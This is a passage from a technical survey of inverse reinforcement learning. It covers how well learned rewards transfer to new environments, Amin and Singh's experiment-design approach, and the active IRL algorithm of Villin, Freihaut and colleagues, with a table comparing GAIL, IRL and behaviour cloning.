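The bound is about 66 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. In a grid world where the two experts faced wind from different directions, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer. With only one expert, the guarantee covers only transfer to environments close to the original, with an error that grows with the difference between the environments.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the learner may also have to estimate a new environment's transitions, which is another source of error. Better demonstrations do not remove that part of the error.

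A few environments may be enough to identify the reward if the researcher can design them. Amin and Singh give a binary search for rewards that depend only on the state. It first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards by making the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment. The agent then chooses between staying in each remaining state and a gamble on those two. With 100 states, about 20 environments would locate every reward to within 1% of the range. Few researchers can control an environment that completely, so Amin and Singh also tested mazes in which only the walls could change. With rewards of up to 10, the largest error in any state still averaged more than 5 for the best method that used a single maze.

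*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that observes the expert in each environment on a fixed list, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For linear rewards, the paper bounds the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals, so more demonstrations from the same list cannot reduce it.

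The test used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the first set of training environments, all pairs differed by similar amounts, while in the second, some pairs differed much more than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Varied differences |
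|---|---|---|
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, environments chosen actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With one environment, new policies trained on the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy, so learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer. GAIL's reward did worst. Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly. The version in the last row skips the initial pass through the environments. The proof requires this pass, but including it made the results slightly worse.

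In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice without the tour needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert that wanders evenly through such a maze reveals that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. All these tests used problems small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.
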